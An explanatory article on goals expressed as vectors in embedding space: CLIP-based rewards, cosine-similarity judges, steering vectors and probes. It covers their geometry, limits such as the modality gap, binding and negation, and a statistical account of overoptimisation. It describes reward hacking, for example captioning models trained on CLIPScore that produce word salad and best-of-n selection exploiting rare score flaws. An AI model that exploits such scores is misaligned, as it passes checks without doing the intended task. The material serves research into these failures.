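# Objectives Defined in Embedding Space: Do Their Directions Mean What Designers Intend?

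## What is an objective in embedding space?

An objective in embedding space is a goal for an AI system expressed as a vector. Neural networks turn images, sentences and other inputs into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and a designer can choose one of these vectors, or a direction in the space they occupy, to represent what the system should achieve. For example, a designer can reward a simulated robot when the vector for an image of its body is close to the vector for the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling", or reward a language model when the vector for its answer is close to the vector for a reference answer. Developers also add an "honesty" vector to a chatbot's internal state, hoping to make it more honest.

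Each of these has an intended objective (a robot that kneels) and a number that stands in for it. The number is easy to compute, but it may not measure what the designer intends. This is harder to ensure when a training process searches for high-scoring outputs, because the process selects for anything that raises the number. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the intended objective is not met.

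### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, that a network assigns to an input. Word embeddings are meant to give similar vectors to words with similar meanings or similar roles in a sentence (Braun, 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*). Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, but three are enough to show the arithmetic.

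Suppose a photograph of a dog on a beach has the embedding (2, 1, 2). The caption "a dog by the sea" has (1, 2, 2), and the caption "a tax form" has (2, −2, −1). The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. For the photograph and the first caption that gives 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, and for the photograph and the tax form 4 − 2 − 2 = 0. Cosine similarity then divides by the lengths of both vectors:

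cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

All three vectors happen to have length 3, so the cosines are 8/9 (about 0.89) and 0. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, 0 that they are perpendicular, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. Doubling every entry of the photograph's vector changes neither cosine, because the cosine depends only on direction. This is why people speak of a direction as the goal.

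Training determines how the encoder uses each entry in an embedding, and nobody assigns the first entry to dogs or the third to water. What "close" means therefore depends on how the encoder was trained.

### How CLIP is trained

Most of the image-based objectives use CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. CLIP consists of two encoders, one for images and one for text, whose outputs can be compared because they have the same number of entries. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) uses a version whose image encoder divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of patches. The text encoder takes the caption as input, and each encoder outputs a single vector of 512 numbers.

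Training works on a batch of N pairs at a time; Radford and colleagues used 32,768. The encoders embed everything in the batch, and the program computes the cosine of every image with every caption. That makes a table of N × N cosines, a little over a billion of them, of which only the 32,768 on the diagonal belong to true pairs. For image number i the loss, the quantity that training lowers, is

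loss(i) = −log [ exp(s(i, i)/T) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/T) ]

where s(i, j) is the cosine between image i and caption j, and T is a scale factor. The fraction inside the brackets works like a probability that the model picks the right caption out of the batch. A matching loss asks each caption to pick out its image. Lowering both pulls true pairs together and pushes mismatched ones apart.

Take a batch of two captions, with T at 0.05 and cosines of 0.30 for the true caption and 0.20 for the wrong one. The fraction comes to 0.88. With cosines of 0.80 and 0.70 it comes to 0.88 again. The loss depends on differences between cosines and is blind to their overall level, so a CLIP cosine is at bottom a comparison and only by courtesy a grade. In practice, Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative value and generally saw values between zero and about 0.4. (Images and captions also settle in separate regions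 of the space, an effect that goes by the name of the modality gap.)

Once trained, CLIP can classify pictures without further labels. The user writes one sentence for each category, CLIP embeds the sentences and the picture, and the user picks the category whose sentence embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's. With a small change, the user can write a single sentence and ask for pictures whose embeddings are close to the sentence's.

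### Activations, and concepts as directions

A language model also uses vectors internally. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each token that every layer modifies in turn. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation. A 32-layer model produces 3,200 activations for a 100-token prompt, so anyone who wants to read a concept from activations has to choose which ones to use.

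Activations depend on context, unlike the older word embeddings, which give "bank" the same vector whether it means a riverbank or a bank in a city. Braun points out that fixed word vectors cannot meaningfully represent a property like truthfulness, since no single word in "The world is flat" is false.

The idea that concepts correspond to directions began with word vectors. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) showed that subtracting the vector for "Man" from the vector for "King" and adding the vector for "Woman" gives a result whose nearest word is "Queen". If this holds in general, the word offset from "Man" to "Woman", meaning the difference between their vectors, is a gender direction that a user can add to other words. How general it is depends on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts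 that one well-known set of word vectors reached 75% accuracy on such analogies but fell below 30% on a larger and more varied collection.

The modern form of the idea is the linear representation hypothesis, which says that neural networks represent the features of their input as directions in activation space. Good evidence for it comes from a small model that other researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activations, could still recover the board from the model's activations. Linear probes were only 62 to 75% accurate at telling whether a square held a black or a white piece, but 99% accurate at telling whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The model represented the board linearly, but by player rather than by color, which is the distinction an outsider would try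 first. Designers who name directions ought to find this a little worrying, because the distinctions they choose may not be the ones their model uses.

The days of the week are evidence against the strong claim that every feature has a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the seven days arranged in calendar order around a circle in the activations of two language models. They also showed by intervention that models use the circle for calculations such as finding which day falls a given number of days after another. No single direction could mean "later in the week" on this circle, because Monday follows Sunday.

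Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) re-examined the circle in *Spokes, not a Ring* and found that even describing the days as a circle overstates the structure. They moved an early activation around the circle at constant speed and observed the model's downstream behaviour, which hardly changed near each day but changed abruptly between days. Natural text did not produce activations in the gaps. The point halfway between Monday and Tuesday exists geometrically but seems to represent nothing. This matters for objectives because an optimiser can push a model into regions that ordinary text never reaches.

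Lee and colleagues conclude that "are concepts linear?" is a poor question. The strong version is false, and no counterexample can refute the weak version, that some features have directions. Researchers can test whether a particular concept is linear in one model, at one layer, on one set of inputs. A designer who relies on a direction is making this kind of local claim, even if no one states it.

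### Three families of objective

The objectives fall into three families according to what sits on the other side of the comparison.

A CLIP reward compares an image with a sentence. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, give the basic form for an agent that learns by trial and error:

reward(state) = cos( image embedding of the rendered state, text embedding of the goal )

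Image editors often use a version that compares changes. In *Constrained Look-ahead Guidance for Interference-Aware Flow Editing* (2026) the directional reward is

cos( edited image − source image, target prompt − source prompt )

with every term an embedding. To turn a photo of a dog into a photo of a cat, the picture should move the way the text moves from "dog" to "cat".

An embedding-based judge compares a text with a reference text:

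score(output) = cos( embedding of the output, embedding of the reference )

Designers usually reshape this number before training on it. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) sets the reward to zero below a threshold and rescales the values above it, so with a threshold of 0.6, a cosine of 0.8 becomes a reward of 0.5. In *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025), where a stronger model writes the references, the reward is the cosine raised to a power. With a power of 4, a cosine of 0.9 becomes 0.66 and a cosine of 0.8 becomes 0.41. Both methods widen the reward gap between good and very good matches while keeping outputs in the same order, except that outputs below the threshold now tie.

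The third family works inside the model, with a concept direction in its activations. Write h for an activation. Steering adds a vector v to it, with a strength α that the user sets:

h′ = h + αv

A probe leaves the activation alone and reads a score from it:

score = w · h + b

where b is a constant. The score can serve as a monitor, or as a reward in training.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that v and w are different mathematical objects, even though both are lists of numbers of the same length and carry the name of the same concept. A toy case shows why. Suppose v and w are both (1, 1) in a network with two-entry activations. If we double the first entry of every activation and halve the weights that read it, the network computes exactly what it did before. But to have the same effect as before, the steering vector must become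 (2, 1), while the probe must become (0.5, 1). Their cosine drops from 1 to 0.8, so a direction that works well for reading a concept may not work well for producing it.

### What makes them attractive

The usual alternatives in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from reward, take a lot of work because someone has to write the reward as a formula or gather a large amount of human feedback. For a simulated humanoid that should stand up, the reward can be the height of the body's centre of mass. A formula for sitting in the lotus position is much less obvious. Rocamonde and colleagues specified that task in one sentence with a CLIP reward.

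Labels also take a lot of work to produce. OpenAI's web page *CLIP* reports that the ImageNet image collection needed more than 25,000 workers to label 14 million pictures, whereas CLIP learned from captions that people had already put online. An embedding-based judge is attractive because it compares meanings, so it should accept a good paraphrase that older scores would mark down for sharing too few words with a reference.

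Steering needs fewer examples than retraining does, often just a set of contrasting prompts, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Probes add little computation because the model computes its activations anyway. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to reward a language model for retracting or correcting its own factual errors. It reported a cost per rewarded attempt of about a ninetieth of that of its reference grader, a larger model with web search. (These probes combine activations from several token positions, so they are somewhat more complex than the one-line formula.) However, there was an upfront cost because the same grader's verdicts were used to train the probes, and any systematic errors in those verdicts are likely to carry over.

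### Four claims about what a direction means

"This direction means honesty" can be a modest statement or a very ambitious one. It helps to separate four claims, which ask more and more of the direction:

1. It sorts ordinary examples correctly.
2. It responds to the concept, and not to a confound, meaning some other property that varied together with the concept in the data.
3. Adding it produces the concept.
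4. It still tracks the concept on outputs that a process has optimised against it.

The claims are ordered more by ambition than by strict logic. For example, the claim about adding the direction matters for steering, but a designer who only wants a score, such as a CLIP reward, can skip it because scoring doesn't involve adding the direction to anything.

Most validation checks whether a direction sorts examples correctly, but a direction can do so for the wrong reason. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a "factuality" direction in Google's Gemma 3 model. They asked yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and read the activations at the answer. The direction they fitted cleanly separated true from false answers on held-out questions. They then placed a short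 conversation before the questions in which the user declares it to be opposite day. After a few turns, the false answers scored as the factual ones. The researchers offer a plausible explanation, that the direction tracked which answer the model treated as expected. On ordinary questions the expected answer is also the true one, so testing on those questions could not have shown which of the two the direction tracked.

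They then fitted a new direction with opposite-day examples included, which removed that confound. The new direction still flipped during longer role-played conversations on questions about the conversation's topic, while basic science questions kept roughly their old scores.

A direction may also carry readable information that the model doesn't use. For example, Gupta and colleagues found that mentioning an early hour shifts a day's activation slightly towards the previous day on the weekday circle, and mentioning a late hour shifts it slightly towards the next day. But when they pushed the activation along the circle, the model's predicted hour barely changed. A push of the same size in another direction, away from the circle, changed it by one to two hours.

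Everything so far concerns inputs that people wrote or activations that researchers adjusted. Optimisation adds a search for high-scoring outputs, which can range from picking the best of a few samples to following the gradient of the score through thousands of training steps. The stronger the search, the less its outputs may resemble the examples used to check the direction.

### A good judge of captions and a bad teacher

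In image captioning, CLIPScore can sort captions well but fail to track their quality when it is used as an optimisation target. CLIPScore is the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of an image and a caption, multiplied by 2.5 to spread the values out, with negative values set to zero.

When CLIPScore is used as a judge, its direction works well for telling right captions from wrong ones. Hessel and colleagues tested it on pairs of human-written captions in which one was wrong for the image, and it scored the correct one higher 99.3% of the time. On a set of expert ratings, it agreed with people better than any earlier measure they compared, even though those measures used four or five human captions per image as references and CLIPScore used none. It was weaker on fine distinctions, and between two correct human captions it matched the majority preference only 56.5% of the time,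 where chance is 50%.

*Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) then used the score as a training target. It took a captioning model that had learned to imitate human captions and trained it further with one of several rewards. In the table, CIDEr measures word overlap with human captions, and the last column shows how often a search with the caption returned the right image first.

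| Reward in further training | CLIPScore | CIDEr | Right image first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 0.758 | 110.3 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr | 0.759 | 124.9 | 20.9% |
| CLIPScore | 0.860 | 11.2 | 42.5% |
| CLIPScore and grammar | 0.793 | 71.0 | 35.8% |

Training on CLIPScore raised CLIPScore but made the captions much worse. For a picture of an airport, the model trained on word overlap wrote "a window of an airport with planes on the runway". The model trained on CLIPScore began with rows of parked planes but ended with "terminal window motion position area motionn". The imitation model's captions and the CLIPScore-trained model's captions differ in raw cosine by about 0.04.

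The failure is only partial. Searches using the CLIPScore model's captions found the right image more often than searches using human captions, and the model's captions mentioned more of the background details that human annotators had listed. The search result is somewhat suspect because the search engine was a CLIP model of the same version that computed the scores in the table. The annotators' lists are independent evidence, but that measure counts the details a caption includes and does not penalize junk around them. The fairest reading is that the model learned to describe more of the picture, and also learned to include stray words because CLIPScore did not penalize them.

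Word salad doesn't lower a caption's CLIP score because of how CLIP was trained. The wrong captions in its training belonged to other images and were mostly real phrases. They hardly ever included word salad, so CLIP had little occasion to learn to separate it from an image. Hessel and colleagues' tests could not have exposed this for much the same reason. Only a process that searches for high scores would tend to find such sentences.

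The repair supports this. The 2022 work made broken captions by repeating, deleting and shuffling words, and trained CLIP's text encoder together with a small added network to recognise them. Adding the resulting grammar score to the reward removed most of the damage to word overlap, along with a good part of the gain in CLIPScore (last row of the table). Human raters preferred these captions to those of the model trained on word overlap by 51% to 31%, and the rest were ties.

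A later, compressed version of CLIP has the same weakness. Li, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *L-CLIPScore*, reduced CLIP to less than a third of its size and found that the smaller model judged captions about as well as the full one. But using its score as the only training signal failed again. Training produced good captions only when they combined that score with a word-overlap score, the kind of measure CLIPScore was meant to replace.

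## What can a cosine score express?

Many different pairs of vectors have the same cosine, so a cosine score must lose some distinctions between images or sentences. Some are lost because of the formula itself, and others because the encoder never learned to represent them in a way that affects the cosine. Better training data can only help with the second kind of loss.

### Cosines that depend on an arbitrary scale

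Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that a model can make good predictions and still have meaningless cosines. They studied matrix factorisation, a simple method for recommender systems. It gives each user and item a vector, and predicts that a user will like an item when the dot product of their vectors is high. Suppose a user has the vector (3, 2) and two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0). The predicted scores are 5 and 3. The cosine between the two films is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so they look fairly similar.

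Multiplying the second entry of every film by ten and dividing the second entry of every user by ten changes the user to (3, 0.2) and the films to (1, 10) and (1, 0). The predictions are still 5 and 3, but the cosine between the films drops to 1/√101, or about 0.10. Both versions make identical predictions, so no amount of data about what users like could show which cosine is right.

Whether training leaves this freedom open depends on the penalty that keeps the model's numbers small. If the penalty applies only to the product of the two tables of vectors, rescaling costs nothing. In one model of this kind, Steck and colleagues found a scaling at which every pair of different items has a cosine of exactly zero. If the penalty applies to each table separately, the cosines are unique, but it remains an open question whether they match what people mean by similarity. (Yao and colleagues' argument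 about probes and steering vectors relies on the same freedom.)

This applies less to CLIP, because CLIP's loss is a function of cosines. Stretching a dimension would change the loss, so the scale is not arbitrary. Training on cosine is one of the remedies Steck and colleagues suggest. They expect deep models trained in other ways to have the same problem or a worse one, but they did not test any.

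The protection covers only the comparisons made during training. CLIP's loss compares images with captions, never two images or two captions, so image-image and caption-caption cosines are by-products of training. An embedding-based judge that averages the activations of an ordinary language model lacks this protection, because that model was trained to predict words.

### Crowded spaces

Even training on cosine doesn't guarantee a useful score. If most of the variation among embeddings lies along a few directions, a condition called anisotropy, those directions largely determine the cosine. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have opposite second entries, yet their cosine is 99/101, or 0.98. In the language model GPT-2, an extreme case, one of the 768 coordinates holds 41% of the variance, and the cosine between two random sentences averages 0.996.

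*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared cosine with eighteen other formulas on nineteen text encoders. On the ten encoders whose embeddings were well spread, the best alternative beat cosine by a trivial 0.001 in rank correlation with the benchmark labels. On the other nine, whose embeddings were crowded together, cosine averaged only 0.324, and a formula that compares the rank order of the entries and ignores their size beat it by 0.053.

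Parupudi then removed the ten strongest directions from the crowded encoders. Cosine's correlation rose to 0.417, and the advantage of the other formulas nearly vanished. Removing ten random directions had very little effect. This is good evidence that crowding is the cause, although the strongest directions may also have carried other information.

A quick check for this is to measure the share of variance in the single most variable coordinate. Parupudi calls an encoder crowded if this share exceeds 1%. Most encoders fine-tuned for cosine passed and most plain language models failed, but E5-Mistral was crowded despite training on a cosine objective. The tests used short, mostly English texts and did not include CLIP, so the results apply most directly to embedding-based judges.

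Word frequency can also distort the score. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, studied pairs of sentences containing the same word, with embeddings from the language model BERT. For the most frequent words, human judges said that 54% of the pairs used the word in the same sense, while a tuned cosine cut-off classified only 25% that way. The embeddings of a common word spread over a larger region, so two uses of it tend to lie further apart. Adding frequency to a regression that predicts human ratings did little to correct the distortion, raising the explained variance only from 44.3% to 44.6%.

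### The modality gap

CLIP has a distortion of its own, the separation of image embeddings from text embeddings that *Mind the Gap* (2022) first reported. A toy model shows what this does to the score. Give every image and every text an embedding of the form

image = (0.8, 0, 0.6u)

text = (0, 0.8, 0.6w)

where u and w are vectors of length one that stand for the content. The first two entries only mark whether the input is an image or a text. The cosine is then 0.36 (u · w), so a perfect match scores 0.36 and an unrelated pair scores 0. Real embeddings are messier than this, but the range is close to the zero to 0.4 that Hessel and colleagues saw in practice. A CLIP reward of 0.3 may be near the best that any ordinary image can reach.

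This ceiling doesn't affect how ordinary images rank for a given sentence, since the marker entries are the same for all of them. The directional reward that image editors use removes the ceiling, because subtracting one image embedding from another cancels the 0.8. But the ceiling only holds for images whose embeddings stay in the image region. An image with the embedding (0, 0.8, 0.6u) would score 0.64 even if its content had nothing to do with the sentence, well above an ordinary image that matches perfectly, and an image generator that optimises the score can search for such images.

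Researchers disagree about where the gap comes from. *Mind the Gap* attributed it to the networks' starting weights. An encoder with random weights maps all its inputs, even random noise, into a narrow cone, and two encoders start with different cones. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributed the gap to contrastive training, the kind CLIP uses, and proposed calling it the "contrastive gap" instead.

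*Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) argued that the main cause is an imbalance of information, since an image usually contains far more than its caption mentions. To test this, its researchers trained on pairs of identical images, then cropped one image in the pair half of the time, which made the gap substantially larger. They also nearly closed the gap by adjusting a set of embeddings directly to lower CLIP's loss. However, *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) recounts an experiment in which moving the two regions of a trained model towards each other raised the loss. These results can both be true if training settles in a local minimum, where every small change raises the loss even though a solution with lower loss exists further away.

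Closing the gap may not improve performance. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that two earlier methods for narrowing it after training could hurt performance, and *Mind the Gap* found that widening it sometimes helped. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that both the gap's consequences and the remedy vary by task.

### An argument that no CLIP-like space can be ideal

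The modality gap affects the level of the score. A more ambitious argument concerns what the score can distinguish at all. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, list four conditions that an ideal space should meet if each image and each text gets one vector of length one:

1. **Basic content.** An image is closer to the name of an object it shows than to the name of one it doesn't show. Two images of the same object with different attributes are closer to each other than to an image of another object.
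2. **Attribute binding.** An image of a red car and a black ball has a different embedding from an image of a black car and a red ball. An image of a red car is also closer to "red" than an image of a black car is.
3. **Spatial relations.** Rearranging the objects changes the embedding, and images that share an arrangement are closer than images that don't.
4. **Negation.** "Not a chair" is further from "chair" than from anything else. "Not a chair" and "not a penguin" are closer together than "chair" and "penguin", because most things are neither.

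According to the abstract, no such space can satisfy any two of these conditions. The main text tries to prove a weaker claim, that a space which meets the first condition cannot meet any of the others. The weaker claim would still be a serious problem for rewards based on embeddings, because a space that handled binding and negation but got basic content wrong would make a poor reward anyway.

The proof starts with an image of two objects, say a car and a ball. Write i( ) for an image embedding and t( ) for a text embedding. Kang and colleagues look for the vector v of length one that makes this quantity as large as possible:

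v · i(car) + v · i(ball) − [sum of v · i(z) over every other object z]

This is the same as

v · [ 2 i(car) + 2 i(ball) − (sum of i over all objects) ]

They assume that the embeddings of all the objects point in varied enough directions to roughly cancel, so the last sum is about zero. The best v is then i(car) + i(ball), scaled to length one. The embedding of a two-object scene is therefore the average direction of its two objects' embeddings, a result called the superposition lemma.

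Attributes come next. The first condition keeps a red car close to cars in general, and the second moves it towards "red", so Kang and colleagues write

i(red car) = (1 − δ) i(car) + p t(red)

i(black ball) = (1 − δ) i(ball) + q t(black)

with a small δ. They choose objects for which each colour is equally typical, so that p is the same for a red car and a red ball, and q the same for a black car and a black ball. By the lemma, the scene with both objects has the direction of the sum:

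(1 − δ) [ i(car) + i(ball) ] + p t(red) + q t(black)

The sum for a black car and a red ball contains the same terms, so the two scenes get the same embedding. This violates the second condition.

### Does the argument hold?

The algebra is fine, but the conditions don't lead to the lemma. The first condition only asks for some cosines to be greater than others, while the lemma makes them as large as possible. That leaves room for a small extra component. Take six entries that stand for car, ball, tree, red, black and "pairing", and place the two scenes at

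red car, black ball: (1, 1, 0, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2)

black car, red ball: (1, 1, 0, 0.3, 0.3, −0.2)

Both scenes have a cosine of 0.67 with "car" and 0 with "tree", so the space represents their basic content correctly. Their cosine with each other is 0.96. The binding condition only requires a value below 1, so this small space meets both conditions.

Kang and colleagues tested the effect of adding random noise to the attribute vectors. The cosine between the swapped scenes was approximately 1, which they took as confirmation. But a cosine of approximately 1 is compatible with the condition as they state it.

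The other two proofs have similar gaps. The one for spatial relations uses three images. Image A shares its objects' locations with image B and a left–right relation with image C, so its spatial component should have a positive dot product with each of theirs. Kang and colleagues derive that one dot product must be the negative of the other. They get this result by pushing each image away from inapplicable captions as strongly as they pull it towards applicable ones. If inapplicable captions count as zero instead, both dot products are positive.

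In the negation proof, "not a chair" becomes the exact opposite of a chair. "Not a chair" and "not a penguin" are then no closer together than "chair" and "penguin". Giving all negated texts a shared component avoids this. Suppose "chair" is (1, 0, 0), "penguin" is (0, 1, 0), "not a chair" is (−1, 0, 1) and "not a penguin" is (0, −1, 1). The two negations now have a cosine of 0.5, compared with 0 for "chair" and "penguin". If images also have a small third entry of 0.2, a picture of a penguin scores 0.14 with "not a chair" and a picture of a chair scores −0.55, so the penguin is correctly rated the better match.

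The argument shows why binding is likely to be weak, but not that an ideal space is impossible. A space optimized only for matching content will lose the pairing of attributes and objects, and CLIP's training mostly rewards matching content.

### Binding is there, but the encoders disagree about it

We can test the lemma on real embeddings. If two scenes with swapped colours had the same embedding, nobody could recover the difference from it. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, first confirmed that CLIP fails at binding when it compares images with captions. They compared each image with two captions that differed only in which object had which attribute. The right caption had the higher cosine 56% of the time on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple shapes, and 50% and 51% of the time on two sets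 of rendered animals, which is no better than chance. People say that CLIP treats its input as a bag of words because the score depends on which things are present and hardly at all on how they go together.

They then examined each encoder separately by training a linear probe to predict the colour of a particular object, such as the cube, from the embedding of a two-object scene. The test used only colour and object combinations absent from the probe's training data. On CLEVR the probes were 96% accurate on image embeddings and 100% on text embeddings.

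Koishigarina and colleagues compare this with the 12% expected from guessing among eight colours. That baseline is too low, because an embedding that recorded both colours without linking them to objects would let a probe guess right about half the time. They also trained encoders to recognise attributes without linking them to objects, and probes on those reached 66% for images and 85% for text. The gap is narrower against this baseline, but still large for images.

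A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Classifiers had to detect a single red sphere among many green spheres and red cubes, where only the combination of colour and shape distinguishes it. They stayed above 80% accuracy with up to 35 objects in the image, while matching the same images to captions did no better than chance.

The two encoders therefore both represent binding, but in different directions. On CLEVR, the weights of the image probes and the text probes had a cosine of only 0.20. The proposed repair, LABCLIP, leaves both encoders alone and learns one matrix A for the text side:

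score = i(image) · A t(caption)

Training raises this score for true captions and lowers it for captions with swapped attributes. After training, the probe weights had a cosine of 0.75, and accuracy at choosing the true caption over the swapped one on held-out CLEVR scenes rose from 58% to 95%. A version trained on captioned photographs improved less, going from 63% to 69% on a test of attributes, from 63% to 82% on a test of relations, and from 62% to 74% on captions with swapped words.

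This contradicts Kang and colleagues, who write that retraining, fine-tuning or re-projecting CLIP's embeddings will still leave a space without the desired properties. Re-projecting helps a great deal with attribute binding. A CLIP reward that used LABCLIP would also still score images against a single direction, because the goal sentence is fixed and A t(goal) is therefore one vector. Rescaling that vector to length one would not change how images rank.

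The evidence on spatial relations is more favourable to Kang and colleagues. They trained a small network to score a caption from CLIP's two embeddings, and it scored 25.4% on a spatial test with four options, which is chance. Their own method keeps a separate vector for every image patch and every word, computes all the cosines between them, and trains a small network on the resulting table. It scored 62.6% with the same training data. This suggests that the single vectors have lost much of the layout, or at least that it is hard to extract from them. However, the training set had only about 20,000 examples, and a larger one might have allowed the first network to extract more.

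Poor binding probably comes from the training data. A batch rarely contains both a red car with a black ball and a black car with a red ball, so CLIP can find the right caption without using which colour belongs to which object. CLIPScore failed to penalise word salad for much the same reason.

### Negation

CLIP does worse than chance on some tests of negation. One benchmark, NegBench, offers four captions for each image. On one of its image sets, when the right caption said that something was absent, CLIP chose it only 3% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, so the score is systematically wrong. A caption that says there is no cat still mentions a cat, which lowers its cosine with an image that doesn't show one.

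In *SpaceVLM*, Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi (2025) argue that no single vector can represent "not a cat". Their proof scores each image by its cosine with the vector, and supposes that every image without a cat scores at least β + δ and every image with one scores at most β, where δ is a positive margin. The average score over many unrelated images cannot stay above zero, so β + δ must be zero or less. They take this as a contradiction, but it isn't one, because β can be negative, for example −0.3 with a δ of 0.2. The vector that points directly away from "cat" would separate the images this way if pictures of cats have clearly positive cosines with "cat" and other pictures have cosines near zero.

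Their own method is better evidence than their proof, and it supports the opposite conclusion. A language model splits a query such as "a dog but not on grass" into the part to include and the part to exclude. CLIP embeds both parts, and the method combines them into a single vector that is close to the first and away from the second. If the two parts have a cosine of 0.8 and the method's threshold is 0.9, the result is about 1.16 times the embedding of the first part minus 0.21 times that of the second. With this method, accuracy on the negated captions rose from 3% to 84%. CLIP's space evidently contains good vectors for "A but not B", but its text encoder doesn't produce them, so the method relies on the language model to interpret the negation.

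In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) tested whether the text encoder represents negation internally. They took 4,000 captions, had a language model write a negated version of each, and trained a linear classifier on the encoder's activations to distinguish the original captions from the negated ones. At the fourth layer, the classifier was at least 99% accurate in all three CLIP models they tried. That alone shows little, because a classifier could do well by detecting words like "no" and "without".

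Sammani and colleagues also used the classifier's weights as a steering vector. They moved the activations of negated queries slightly in that direction at every layer, then searched 25,000 photographs with the resulting embeddings. A multimodal language model judged whether the top result showed the right scene without the unwanted object. Steering raised the success rate from 44.9% to 54.3%. A version of CLIP fine-tuned on 12 million examples with negated captions reached 53.1%, although a smaller judge model rated that version slightly above steering. On a second test, with unusual images and only ten queries, steering raised the success rate from 60% to 80%.

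The steering vector is the same for every query, so it cannot encode that the fridge should be excluded and the kitchen kept. Any such effect must come from how the later layers combine the vector with the rest of the sentence. Steering too strongly also made the results worse.

Sammani and colleagues blame both the scarcity of negated captions in CLIP's training data and the geometry of single vectors. The success of simple vector arithmetic suggests that training is the larger cause, at least for short queries. But adding negated captions has not reliably fixed the problem. In their NegBench results, ordinary CLIP's top image showed the right scene for 46.7% of queries, and for 39.4% it also left out the unwanted object. So when the scene was right, the image satisfied the negation roughly 84% of the time, probably often by luck, since most photographs don't contain any given object. For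 the version fine-tuned on 12 million examples, the figure is roughly 87%.

### Limits that come with the formula

Other limits would remain even with perfect training data. An embedding has a length of one, which everything it represents has to share. If the vectors for different objects are perpendicular, the squares of an image's cosines with them add up to at most 1. An image that represents k objects equally therefore has a cosine of at most 1/√k with each, which is 0.71 for two objects, 0.5 for four and 0.33 for nine. Kang and colleagues saw this kind of dilution in CLIP. The more labelled objects a photograph contained, the lower its average cosine with their names, and beyond six to eight objects that average was about the same as for images of random noise.

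Cosine similarity scales every embedding to the same length, so information about which attributes belong to which object has to share that length with information about the objects themselves. Koishigarina and colleagues found that LABCLIP was slightly worse than CLIP at classifying images of single objects, as one would expect if emphasising the pairing leaves less room for the objects.

A cosine also adds up the contributions of each part, so a strong match on one part can make up for a missing one. Suppose the goal is "a red car in the snow" and its embedding gives equal weight to red, car and snow, as (1, 1, 1). An image of a red car on a dry road, at (1, 1, 0), scores 0.82, and so does an image of a white car in the snow, at (0, 1, 1). The score doesn't show which part is missing, and an agent trained on it would get most of the reward without finishing the task.

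## Why can a good direction fail when it is maximised?

A score that ranks ordinary outputs well can still lead to bad ones when a process searches hard for its maximum. Much of the explanation is statistical and applies to any imperfect score, whether or not it uses embeddings.

### Goal plus error

Split the score of an output into two parts:

score = goal + error

The goal is how much of the intended quantity an output has, and the error is everything else that moves the score. Suppose the two are independent and normally distributed across outputs, with standard deviations of 1 for the goal and 0.75 for the error. Their sum, the score, then has a standard deviation of 1.25 and a 0.8 correlation with the goal, a correlation that would be excellent for an automatic judge.

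Now generate 100 outputs and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. On average the winning score lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, or 3.1 points. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for how much of that is real, with everything measured from its average:

expected goal = score × Var(goal) / [Var(goal) + Var(error)]

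The fraction here is 0.64, so the winner gains 2.0 points on the goal and 1.1 points of error. The score overstates how good the winner is, but selection still helps. Picking from 10,000 outputs would raise the gain on the goal to 3.1 points.

Now suppose one output in a thousand carries an extra error of +10. Ordinary checks will probably miss this, because the correlation falls only from 0.80 to 0.78 and a test set of 200 outputs has an 82% chance of containing no flawed outputs. But at least one flawed output appears among 100 samples about 10% of the time, and among 10,000 samples almost always. When that happens, a flawed output gets the highest score, because even the best of 10,000 ordinary outputs scores only about 4.8.

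The damage depends on how good the flawed outputs are. The table gives the winner's average goal when there is no flaw, when the flaw is unrelated to quality, and when every flawed output is poor, with a goal of −2.

| Samples | Chance of a flawed output | No flaw | Flaw unrelated to quality | Flawed outputs are poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
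| 1,000 | 63% | 2.6 | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 3.1 | 1.2 | −2.0 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 3.5 | 2.0 | −2.0 |

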